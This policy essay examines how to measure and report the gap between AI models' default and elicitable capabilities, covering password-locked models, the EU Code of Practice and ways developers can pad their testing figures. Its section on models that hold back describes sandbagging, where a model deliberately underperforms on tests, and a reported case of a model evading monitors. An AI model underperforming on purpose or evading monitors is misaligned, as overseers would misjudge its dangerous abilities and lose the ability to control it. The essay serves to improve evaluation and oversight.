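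METR had the opposite experience with GPT-4. Before the model's release, METR forecast how quickly the public would surpass its own elicitation, and Barnes told Filan that the public's progress was at the low end of that forecast. GPT-4 kept improving, but mostly because OpenAI kept training it, and nobody found a single prompt that transformed it.

The two cases probably differ because the original testers put in different amounts of effort. METR worked hard to get around GPT-4's weaknesses, even having a person operate a web browser for the model because METR expected somebody to build a proper tool soon. Meta's testers left simple improvements for others to find. A gap measured in hindsight therefore reflects the quality of the first test as much as the amount of hidden ability models have in general.

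Estimating the gap in hindsight also mixes two kinds of progress. Some later gains come from methods the developer could have tried before release, and others from methods nobody had invented yet. Only the first kind counts against the developer, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to worry about both. Popular models also attract far more attempts than obscure ones, and a criminal who finds a better method has good reason not to publish it. If two years pass without a reported gain, the gap may be small, or people may have closed it without publishing their methods.

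### Gains as training compute

A gain of 10 points on a mathematics test isn't comparable to a gain of 10 points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit. They take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its score with some improvement, such as access to a web browser. They then estimate C′, the amount of training that a model would need to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

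CEG = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model with only about 7 times its training compute, so Davidson and colleagues could establish a gain of just over 7.

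Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some were worth more than 20 times. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. They ran no experiments and relied on published comparisons, which often gave only a minimum, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The survey's 20 was not a maximum, although AISI's guide says that elicitation can be worth "between five and twenty times" the training compute.

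The conversion also depends on how quickly a test's scores rise with training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, a gain of d points is worth

CEG = 10<sup>d/b</sup>

A 15-point gain on a test is equivalent to using about 5.6 times the compute if b = 20, and about 32 times if b = 10. A developer could make its gap look small by reporting it in the unit, or on the test, that gives the smaller number. A large gain on one test also may not extend to others. Teaching a model to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute on one measure but gave no benefit on many others.

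Compute-equivalent gain lets evaluators compare known improvements, but it doesn't reveal unknown ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest using past gains to set a safety buffer, so that precautions start before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a score of 60 would be dangerous and later improvements usually add 15 points, precautions should start at 45.

A comment under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, proposes another extrapolation. Developers train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming exercises, so scores on those tasks are probably close to the best the model can achieve. Testers could cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, the model would do equally well on messier work. If a model scores 80 on the trained tasks and 45 on messy ones of similar difficulty, the gap on the messy ones would be at most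 about 35. Few methods give an upper limit as this one does, but the limit depends heavily on the two sets of tasks being similarly difficult. The commenter guesses that the gap has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing S* by building a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, on tasks that included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

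The success of a method is then easy to calculate:

recovery = (S<sub>recovered</sub> − S<sub>locked</sub>) / (S<sub>password</sub> − S<sub>locked</sub>)

If a model scores 10 when locked, 50 with the password and 42 after elicitation, the testers have recovered 32 of 40 points, or 80 percent.

Fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden ability when the model had to write a long answer, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on an easy-to-recognise subset of problems also improved performance on the others. When the researchers had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, rewarding good answers still recovered most of the ability, provided the examples weren't too poor.

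The method worked poorly when the examples were often wrong or when the model couldn't imitate them well. More examples of the same sort didn't help. This matters for the most capable models, because testers can't write a good example of something no human can do.

Taylor and colleagues built on this work and on *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper in which Hofstätter and colleagues also tried to recover abilities hidden behind a password. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the password had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 points on some test without giving any hint about the answers, which proved that the model still had the ability. Training on a single correct answer, which had exposed one sandbagging model during the game, restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but training on examples from other tests, where the models weren't sandbagging,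 did not. This result is less encouraging than what Greenblatt and colleagues found, perhaps because the people who prepared these models were trying to defeat the testers.

The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a jump in the score after training can mean either that a model was holding back or that it learned something from the training. The difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the model, but hardly at all when estimating what a criminal with permission to fine-tune it could do.

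A tester could use a method's recovery rate on planted abilities to estimate the elicitation gap in a new model. Suppose the method recovers 80 percent of planted abilities and raises the new model's score from 40 to 52. If it also recovered 80 percent of the new model's hidden ability, the whole gap would be 12 / 0.8 = 15 points, and 3 would remain. This is one of the few ways to estimate what remains hidden, but it assumes that real hidden abilities are as easy to recover as planted ones.

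Recent work gives reasons to doubt that. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier planted abilities were so easy to recover that recovering them is weak evidence about more capable models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a simple method that needed no training only partly recovered a planted ability. If real abilities are harder to recover than planted ones, the true recovery rate might be 40 percent instead of 80. The whole gap in the example would then be 30 points, 18 of them still unseen.

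### What academic studies disclose

Academic papers could be a good source of independent scores if readers knew how the researchers obtained them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to sort 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested AI models in fields including medicine, law, programming and education. For 12,668 of these, it could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

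The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. That is roughly 30 percent more than Anthropic's improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed they were run 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52. Researchers clearly tend to test weaker models than the best available, but the estimated size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay.

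The findings about elicitation come from the 4,766 papers whose full text the software could read:

| What the paper should state | Share that did |
|---|---|
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied | 1.18% |

Each percentage covers only papers to which the item applied. The reasoning figure, for instance, comes from 524 papers on models that had a reasoning mode.

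Gringras and Salahshoor study what they call the publication elicitation gap, the difference between the systems that a paper tested and the systems that a reader would think it was about. They estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A study of an old model with excellent elicitation would have a small G and a large publication gap, so the 10.45 points don't measure how much ability the researchers missed. Papers that omit their settings may still have used good ones, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with better elicitation.

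One illustration shows how poor set-up choices might add up on a test of software repair, where a score of 80.8 percent falls to about 10 after nine downgrades, such as removing tools. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements from that test, and each of those also switches to a different model. The illustration makes it plausible that weak set-ups hide a lot of ability, but quoting the 70-point drop as an elicitation gap would be a mistake.

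For a regulator, the low disclosure rates matter more than the lag. If a paper reports that an AI system failed but not whether the system had tools, the regulator can't use it as an independent check on a developer's score.

### The developer that stops at 43

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can plan a cyber attack. The model scores 40 out of 100 by default. The developer rewrites the prompt a few times, reaches 43 and reports an elicitation gap of 3 points. An outside team then spends a month building tools and fine-tuning the model, and reaches 58.

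The developer's arithmetic was correct, but the 3 points measured only the gain from its own weak attempts. The gap from the default was at least 18 points, so the developer's final score was at least 15 points too low. The developer could have tried and reported 200 more prompts of the same kind and still estimated the gap at 3 points.

Now suppose a rival has an identical model and does the harder work itself. To see what happens to the reported gaps, suppose also that the best achievable score is 60, which neither company knows:

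| | Careless developer | Diligent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | 40 | 40 |
| Best score found | 43 | 58 |
| Reported gap | 3 | 18 |
| Ability still unseen | 17 | 2 |

The developer that has missed far less reports a gap six times larger. If newspapers treat a large gap as a sign of a poorly understood model, or a law caps the gap at 5 points, the careless developer will be judged more favorably than the diligent one. Developers would then have a reason to stop looking for capabilities they missed, since that is the easiest way to report a small gap.

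*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers may want their systems to seem less capable in tests of dangerous abilities, and could even train them to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators.

Rewarding large gaps instead, as proof of a thorough search, would encourage developers to inflate the gap. The careless developer could take away the model's command line, call the resulting score of 20 the default, and report a gap of 23 without discovering anything. It could also eliminate the gap by building its best prompts into the default.

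These problems shrink if the comparison starts from the developer's best score instead of its default. An outside team gets a fixed budget and tries to beat that score. It would add 15 points to the careless developer's 43, and at most 2 to the diligent developer's 58. The developer can then keep the measured gap small only by searching well or by making sure the outside team searches badly. An auditor would have to check that the team was skilled and had the same access to the model as the developer's own staff. Any reporting rule should require disclosure of the methods, so that a later team could start where the previous one stopped.

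### Models that hold back

All of these estimates become unreliable if the model deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model could score 60 but limits itself to 40 whenever it recognises a test. It scores 40 both by default and with better prompts, so the developer reports a gap of zero. An outside team also gets 40, which appears to confirm the result. Converting the gain into training compute gives zero too. Testing an elicitation method on planted abilities doesn't reveal the problem, because the method can recover every one of them and still fail on a model that resists in a different way. Users may eventually see the model score 60, but only after its release.

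A model can underperform without planning to. Barnes told Filan that models sometimes give up on a task or wrongly say they can't do it, and that a model might do worse on a sinister-looking task because it has learned to act harmless. A model that recognises a test may also behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Careful testers can often fix such failures once they notice them, but a model that underperforms strategically may adapt to the fix.

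In 2024 Barnes wasn't worried about deliberate sandbagging, because she thought models weren't capable enough to do it consistently. That argument weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors in those tests, so they don't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, a low score from Astra is harder to interpret than one from GPT-4, because testers can no longer assume that they would notice a model underperforming on purpose.

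Fine-tuning is the most promising defence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, relies on it partly because a scheming model could resist such training only after a sudden jump in capability. Developers can look for such jumps by comparing each model with its predecessors. But the training needs good examples, and better ones may still raise the score. Taylor and colleagues also warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for their own reasons. Their tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended work.

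Anyone who publishes an estimate of the gap should therefore state which kind of shortfall it covers. Strong evidence that human users couldn't get much more out of a model is useful to a regulator worried about fraud, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model would reveal its full ability to the company that built it.

### When the gap is worth more than a count

Input counts are better than gap estimates for some decisions. If testers want to know how often a model deletes files without permission, there is no score to raise, and they can use the number of independent runs to calculate an upper limit on the rate. A gap estimate is also unnecessary once a model has passed the danger threshold, because better elicitation can only push it further past that threshold.

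The elicitation gap matters most when somebody wants to release a model because it scored below a threshold. Suppose a score of 60 would require stronger safeguards, and the developer reports 43 after 5,000 person-hours. A regulator can't judge from the hours whether a margin of 17 points is enough. If a competent outside team then reaches 58 in one month, the regulator has evidence that the margin is too small and could require the safeguards now, without waiting for a score of 60.

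If the outside team had instead reached only 45, the regulator would have some reason to accept the margin. The strength of that reason would depend on what the team tried, since past gains ranged from METR's 8 points on GPT-4 to 95 points on CyberSecEval 2. The model in the second case started at 5 percent, which probably looked safe. A low score with a small gap is reassuring only if the testers gave the model the tools, repeated attempts and training that an attacker would.

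## Writing a reporting rule and checking the figures

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to test the most powerful models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". By default, this means any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

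### What the European Code requires

The Code's requirements for testing are mostly in an appendix, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the July 2025 text:

| Subject | What a company that signs has to do |
|---|---|
| Time | Give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code suggests 20 business days or more for most tests |
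| Compute | Pay for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Staffing | Provide adequate staff and engineering support, including to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores |
| Expertise | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, as indicated by a relevant PhD, a widely used test or three years of relevant work |
| Elicitation | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques, match what relevant attackers could do, and match the tools the model is expected to have in use |
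| Independence | Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable |

The 20 business days is the only amount of testing effort in this list, and it is an example rather than a fixed minimum. A company could argue that a simple test needs only 12 days, and the regulator could argue that a new and difficult one needs 40. The two hypothetical fourteen-day tests each had 10 business days, half the number in the example.

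The Code requires only "adequate" compute and staffing. The EU's AI Office has to decide what that means, using a report that the company sends by the time it releases the model. The report covers the test results, the elicitation methods, and the access and resources that internal and outside testers received. Outside evaluators may describe their resources to the AI Office directly, so the developer can't edit their account of problems such as a slow connection or a low usage cap.

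The independence requirement is easier to get around. A developer could advertise for evaluators for 20 business days, offer poor pay and strict confidentiality terms, and truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The Code would still require the developer to justify the missing outside test and to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. An auditor could read the advertisement and ask a few likely evaluators why they declined.

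### The numerical targets in an earlier draft

The Code almost had many more numbers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed potential "key performance indicators", including these:

| Indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest risks, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% |
| The same comparison for lower risks | 33% |
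| Tests for the highest risks that count as state of the art | 80% |
| Tests for the highest risks that somebody has reproduced | 50% |
| Research hours that staff spend on exploratory safety research | 10% |

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* described the indicators as preliminary examples. The first indicator is the most interesting because it compares safety testing with the effort a company makes when it wants a model to perform well. If engineers spend 40,000 hours making a coding product work and 500 hours trying to get the same model to hack, a low hacking score is weak evidence that the model can't hack. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a think tank's commentary on the negotiations, acknowledges that the underlying commitment may sound very prescriptive.

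The 75 percent target would also have been easy to game. With a 40,000-hour project as the comparison, it comes to 30,000 hours. If the company split the project into four products of 10,000 hours each, the target would fall to 7,500 hours, with no change in the work on either side.

A company can game the reproduction target in a different way, by leaving unreproduced tests out of its report. A company with 20 tests, six of them reproduced, is at 30 percent. It could reach 50 percent by paying for four more reproductions, or by omitting eight of the unreproduced tests, which would make the share 6 out of 12 but show the regulator less evidence than before.

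The next version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has no indicators. It says that the drafters "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final text. It gives no specific reason, but its general principles call for measures that resist circumvention, for example by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, and a percentage of engineering hours is clearly a proxy. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presents the new version as more streamlined.

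Companies had also objected. One lobbying paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argues that a required percentage of engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage automated tools. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the German economics ministry in February 2025, according to two records in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament: *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Another paper from the campaign, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, says the indicators "set perverse incentives". There is no public evidence that the lobbying caused the change, and the drafters may have had the same doubts themselves.

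Microsoft was right that a target for hours discourages automation, but its proposal to regulate outcomes instead is hard to carry out. The immediate outcome of a test for dangerous abilities is a score, which the developer usually wants to be low. A more useful outcome is whether a capable outside team can later get a higher score.

### American laws and voluntary standards

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no figure for testing effort. A developer could report the extent of outside involvement in hours, but a sentence naming the evaluators and what they evaluated would probably meet the requirement.

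The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on record-keeping. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them, though it did not specify a number of days, hours or runs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives developers a template for describing tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, a report should state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities (elicitation). A developer can meet a standard like this with weak elicitation, as long as it describes the weakness. The description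 is still useful, because a reader who learns that the testers used only default prompts knows to be suspicious of a low score.

Another gap is the meaning of "adequate access". In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators can send prompts, read answers and get minimal information about the model. At the second, they get partial access to its inner workings and substantial information. At the third, they get full access and comprehensive information. The levels are separate from the time allowed for testing, so an evaluator could have full access for two days or basic access for two months.

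Developers have resisted the higher levels. Several model providers wrote in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* that the second draft's provisions on deeper access were "a red line" because of the risks to security and intellectual property. They wanted outsiders to work only through an API, the connection that software uses to send a model requests. The security worry is reasonable, because a stolen model could do more harm than a poor test. But fine-tuning helped expose the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game, and an evaluator who can only send prompts can't fine-tune a model. A developer could address both concerns by letting evaluators fine-tune its models on its own secure computers.

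The final Code keeps deeper access optional. Evaluators should get a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate", and developers must consider the security risks. The level of access evaluators had would be worth including in a public report, because it is short, hard to inflate and easy for the evaluator to confirm.

### Credit for a well-written sentence

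A rule about what developers must write can reward good writing. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published a rating of 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. The raters used 65 criteria, and the companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. Among other things, the raters looked for a justification that the company's elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers could do.

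A company could earn credit for this with a sentence such as "Our staff know our models better than any realistic attacker, so our elicitation exceeds what an attacker could achieve." It could write that in a minute and then test the model with default prompts. A second company might spend a month on fine-tuning but mention only "appropriate elicitation" in its framework. The first company would score higher on this criterion.

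The rating grades policies and isn't presented as an inspection of tests, so leaving out test quality isn't a mistake. Written commitments also matter, since the public can hold a company to them. But it would be a problem if a regulator or an insurer treated the score as evidence of how well a company tests its models.

A rule could reduce the reward for careful wording by requiring a record for every such claim. For example, a company that claims to match attackers' elicitation might have to attach a dated comparison of its methods with the best published ones, with the score from each. A company that hadn't run the comparison would have nothing to attach, even if its claim was carefully worded.

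### A minimum or disclosure only

A legal minimum for testing effort protects testers from launch deadlines and stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But a regulator has to know how much effort is enough, which varies by test and changes with each generation of models. A minimum that is too low may also give a weak test official approval.

Disclosure requires less knowledge in advance, because the regulator asks what each company did and compares the answers. But disclosure works only if expert staff read the reports and can respond to a bad one. When the Code came out, the experts who had drafted it urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

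A reporting rule can combine minimums with disclosure. Minimums make the most sense where falling short makes the result nearly worthless. For example, a rule could require that the developer test the version it releases, that runs be long enough for the task, and that an outside team try to beat the developer's best score. Person-hours and headcount are better disclosed without a minimum, since no particular number of either is enough and both are easy to inflate.

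Any of these requirements is a heavier burden for a small company. Five people testing for 20 business days work 800 hours, which is about 1 percent of a year's work at a company with 50 employees and about 0.01 percent at one with 5,000. The second draft of the Code set the target for exploratory research at zero for small companies and for companies that release only open-source models. In the final Code, small companies may submit less detailed reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

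Reducing paperwork for small developers is safer than reducing testing, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. A regulator could also lend small developers its test environments or pay for the outside team. The problem may be limited so far, since the Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

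### One number or several

Journalists and investors would like a single score for testing effort, and a regulator with many reports to read might too. Whoever produces one has to decide how far a high figure on one measure makes up for a low figure on another.

Averaging effort measures lets one high score offset low scores on the rest. For example, an index might average six measures, each scaled so that 100 is normal for the industry. A company that scores 400 on agent runs and 40 on each of the other five gets (400 + 5 × 40) / 6 = 100, which looks normal. Many companies would probably raise their score this way, since runs are the easiest of the six to multiply. Using the lowest score instead of the average would give this company 40, but then an error in one measure could decide the result.

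Reporting several numbers separately avoids having to weight them, but a company can then advertise only the flattering ones. A rule should therefore require companies to publish all of them in one table, with blanks clearly marked. If a company reports 200,000 runs and leaves the number of distinct scenarios blank, readers can at least see what is missing.

### Fixed or changing requirements

Fixed requirements let companies plan ahead and let readers compare reports from year to year. But a fixed token budget soon becomes too small, and AISI's hacking tests showed that a small budget also hides how fast models are improving.

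The Code deals with this by requiring the "state of the art", a standard that rises without anyone amending the text, but a company may not know whether the method it used last spring still qualifies. The drafters also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time to leave a token budget unchanged, given how quickly models have improved.

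A regulator could keep the list of reported items fixed and revise only the amounts, perhaps once a year. It should base the new amounts on test results, because basing them on the previous year's reports would encourage companies to under-report. If scores on a group of tasks are still rising at 50 million tokens, the budget for those tasks should go up, whatever the average company used.

### Public or confidential figures

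Publishing figures lets outsiders question them, for example when a score is far below what another team got from the same model. But it also encourages people to rank companies, which gives companies a reason to pad their figures. Publishing some details would also help attackers or let developers train their models on the tests.

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Companies publish summaries if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* suggested that companies could replace a description of all tests and results in their technical documentation with "a general statement explaining any testing", which would protect trade secrets but which nobody could check.

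Companies could reasonably publish the totals, the model version, the access level, the token limits and the elicitation methods, and give the regulator the test questions and transcripts in confidence. The regulator could also publish its audit results, including how often a company's figures were wrong. Otherwise the public would have to trust the regulator as much as it now has to trust the companies.

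### Drawing a fair sample of the logs

The Code requires a company to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Even with five, a reader will probably notice straight away if the model refused to answer in most runs.

Five is too few to rule out much, though. If 10 percent of the runs have a serious fault, such as a broken tool, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is

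1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%

If five samples show no faults, up to 45 percent of the runs could still have them, at 95 percent confidence. A reader needs 29 samples to have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 10 percent of runs. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and it probably should whenever a release depends on the result.

Under the Code, the company draws the sample, so an employee could keep drawing new sets until one looked good. If the model refused in 30 percent of the runs, a random set of five has about a 17 percent chance of containing no refusals, and the employee would need about six attempts, on average, to get one. That set would no longer be a random sample, because the employee would have chosen it for its results.

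A regulator can prevent this in three steps. First, the company sends it a numbered list of all the runs, with a fingerprint of each transcript. Next, the regulator picks numbers from the list at random. Finally, the company hands over those transcripts, and the regulator checks them against the fingerprints. The company can no longer swap or edit a transcript without the regulator noticing, although it could have left embarrassing runs off the list. To detect missing runs, the regulator can compare the number of tokens in the listed runs with the company's records of computer use.

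### Repeating the test

An outside team can repeat a company's test with the same prompts, tools and limits to check whether the company reported its result correctly, or it can try to get a higher score to check whether the company's result was too low. The careless developer in the earlier example reported a score of 43, but better elicitation reached 58. An exact repeat would have given about 43 again and made that figure look more trustworthy.

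Exact repeats are still worth doing, because they catch broken software, mistaken scoring and invented results. Anyone comparing the results has to allow for chance. When a model solves 43 percent of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points. If the outside team uses 100 new tasks of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the two scores could easily differ by 10 points even if both were reported honestly. An auditor who accused the company over a difference of that size would often be wrong.

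After the company submits its report, the regulator should choose which tests to repeat. If the company chooses, it will offer the tests it ran most carefully. The second draft included a target of 50 percent but no rule about who would choose. If the regulator chooses at random, repeating even two tests out of 20 would give the company a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Registering the method in advance

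A company can game its figures after seeing results by calling a weak set-up the "default", dropping a threat model that went badly, or stopping testing when the numbers look good. This would be harder if the company had filed a plan beforehand that stated the threat models, scenarios, token limits, stopping rule and danger threshold, as well as which activities count as testing hours.

Medical researchers have registered their trials for years, with mixed success. In 2019 Ben Goldacre and colleagues published a comparison of 67 trials in five leading journals with the plans the researchers had filed. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had misreported outcomes, for example by leaving out a planned outcome or adding a new one without saying so. The plans made this possible to detect, but the journals mostly hadn't checked. A registry of AI tests would need someone assigned to compare each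 plan with its report.

A strict plan could also make the testing worse. Red teamers often find serious problems by following up an unexpected answer, and the Code requires open-ended testing. Registration should allow changes, as long as testers date them and give a reason. A company could also reserve some of its hours, perhaps a third, for unplanned work and report them on a separate line. The regulator should keep the plans confidential until testing is over, so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests.

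### When somebody finds a missed ability

Sometimes the best check on a test comes months later, when a user gets the model to do something the developer reported it couldn't do. The Code requires a company to update its report if it has reason to believe its case for releasing the model no longer holds. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar past assessments were.

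A regulator could add a company's largest previous miss to the score it reports for a new model. Suppose outside teams have re-examined a company's last five models and obtained scores 4, 6, 9, 15 and 18 points higher than the company did. The company now reports 43 for a new model, and a score of 60 would require stronger safeguards. Adding 18 gives 61, so the company should add the safeguards now. A rival whose scores nobody had beaten by more than 3 points could release a model with the same reported score without the stronger safeguards. The rule would therefore reward companies for careful elicitation, which few effort measures do.

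To keep the comparison fair, the outside teams should have the same budget for every company, and the regulator should count only gains from methods that existed before the release.

Fines are a cruder tool. If padding its figures saves a company $300,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, a fine has to exceed $3 million to make padding unprofitable on average. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so the regulator would need to catch more than 30 percent of the companies that pad. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a low chance of discovery could deter a large company. But many padded figures are literally true, and a court might not regard them as violations.

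Punishing companies for every ability their tests missed would be a mistake, because they would make misses harder to find. Under the Code, a company may not retaliate against certain outside researchers who test a model after its release, as long as they follow basic rules. It also normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* had argued that outside assessors should not be able to publish results themselves. That restriction would have let companies keep their misses out of the record.

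### Evaluators inside the company

Logs and reports show the tests that a company chose to record. An evaluator who works inside the company can also hear about tests that managers cancelled, read engineers' messages expressing concerns about strange results, and see whether warnings reached the people who decide on a release. This is the main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies for months at a time.

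The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and normally moves them to a different plant after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The inspectors work for the government, and the plant's owner can't send them away. An AI company that invites evaluators into its offices can usually send them away, and may also be able to decide which projects they see and what they publish.

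Some confidentiality is legitimate, because an embedded evaluator may learn trade secrets or the details of an unfixed vulnerability. A reporting rule could limit confidentiality by requiring disclosure of who can end the arrangement, which subjects are off limits, how many of the evaluator's requests the company refused, and how much text it removed from the final report. Readers who learned that the company had refused 12 of 50 requests wouldn't know what those 12 were, but they could ask about them.

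Embedding someone at the company also doesn't replace an outside attempt to beat the company's score, because a person who spends a year with the company's engineers may come to share their ideas about what the model can't do.

### Two reports on the same model

Two companies, here called Harrow and Linden, have built identical models. Each tests whether its model can break into company networks, and a score of 60 would require stronger safeguards. Both also watch for attempts by the model to escape from the test environment, and neither sees any. They publish these figures:

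| | Harrow | Linden |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | 60 | 25 |
| Person-hours | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Agent runs | 200,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens | 96 billion | 48 billion |
| Testers | 300 | 20 |
| Coverage of threat models | 95% | 70% |
| Points gained through elicitation | 23 | 18 |
| Best hacking score | 43 | 58 |

Harrow made more effort by every measure, and its model also looks safer. A regulator then checks each line:

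| Line | Check | Harrow | Linden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Compare the fingerprints of the tested and released versions | 9 days on the released version | 25 days |
| Person-hours | Draw 40 recorded hours at random and ask to see the work | 6 were safety testing | 38 were safety testing |
| Agent runs | Count the distinct scenarios | 50 | 1,500 |
| Tokens | Let 60 failed runs continue to 20 million tokens | 9 succeed | None succeed |
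| Testers | Give each team a model with ten planted faults | Finds 2 | Finds 8 |
| Coverage | Compare the tests with 25 routes listed by outside specialists | 10 tested | 18 tested |
| Points gained | Repeat the default test with the tools in the released product | Default of 40, gain of 3 | Default of 40, gain of 18 |
| Best score | Give an outside team a month to beat it | Reaches 58 | Reaches 59 |

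Harrow's figures could all be accurate and still be misleading. It spent 51 of its 60 days on an earlier version of the model. Most of its recorded hours were ordinary debugging. Judging by the sample, only about 1,800 of its 12,000 hours were safety testing, compared with about 2,850 of Linden's 3,000.

The line for Harrow's runs is the most misleading. Harrow repeated 50 scenarios 4,000 times each, so up to 6 percent of such scenarios could trigger an escape attempt. A reader who treated all 200,000 runs as independent would wrongly conclude that the model tries to escape in fewer than 0.002 percent of runs. Linden's 1,500 scenarios lower the limit from 6 percent to 0.2 percent. Harrow also stopped every run at 500,000 tokens, too early for some of the attacks to succeed.

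Harrow's 300 testers included 280 employees who had each logged in once. It reached 95 percent coverage by testing 19 of the 20 routes on its own short list, while Linden had tested 21 of 30. It got its 23-point gain by removing the model's command line for the default test, which lowered the starting score from 40 to 20. The Code requires tests to match the tools a model will have in use, so it would forbid Harrow from relying on that default test as evidence of what the model can do.

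Comparing fingerprints and counting scenarios takes an auditor an afternoon, while the outside team needs a month and deep access to both models. A regulator short of money could start with the quick checks and send the outside team only to companies that fail them, plus a few others chosen at random.

Without checks, the regulator would probably worry about Linden, whose score is two points below the threshold, and leave Harrow alone. After the outside team's work, the scores are 58 and 59. Both companies should add the stronger safeguards, and Harrow should have to repeat its tests.
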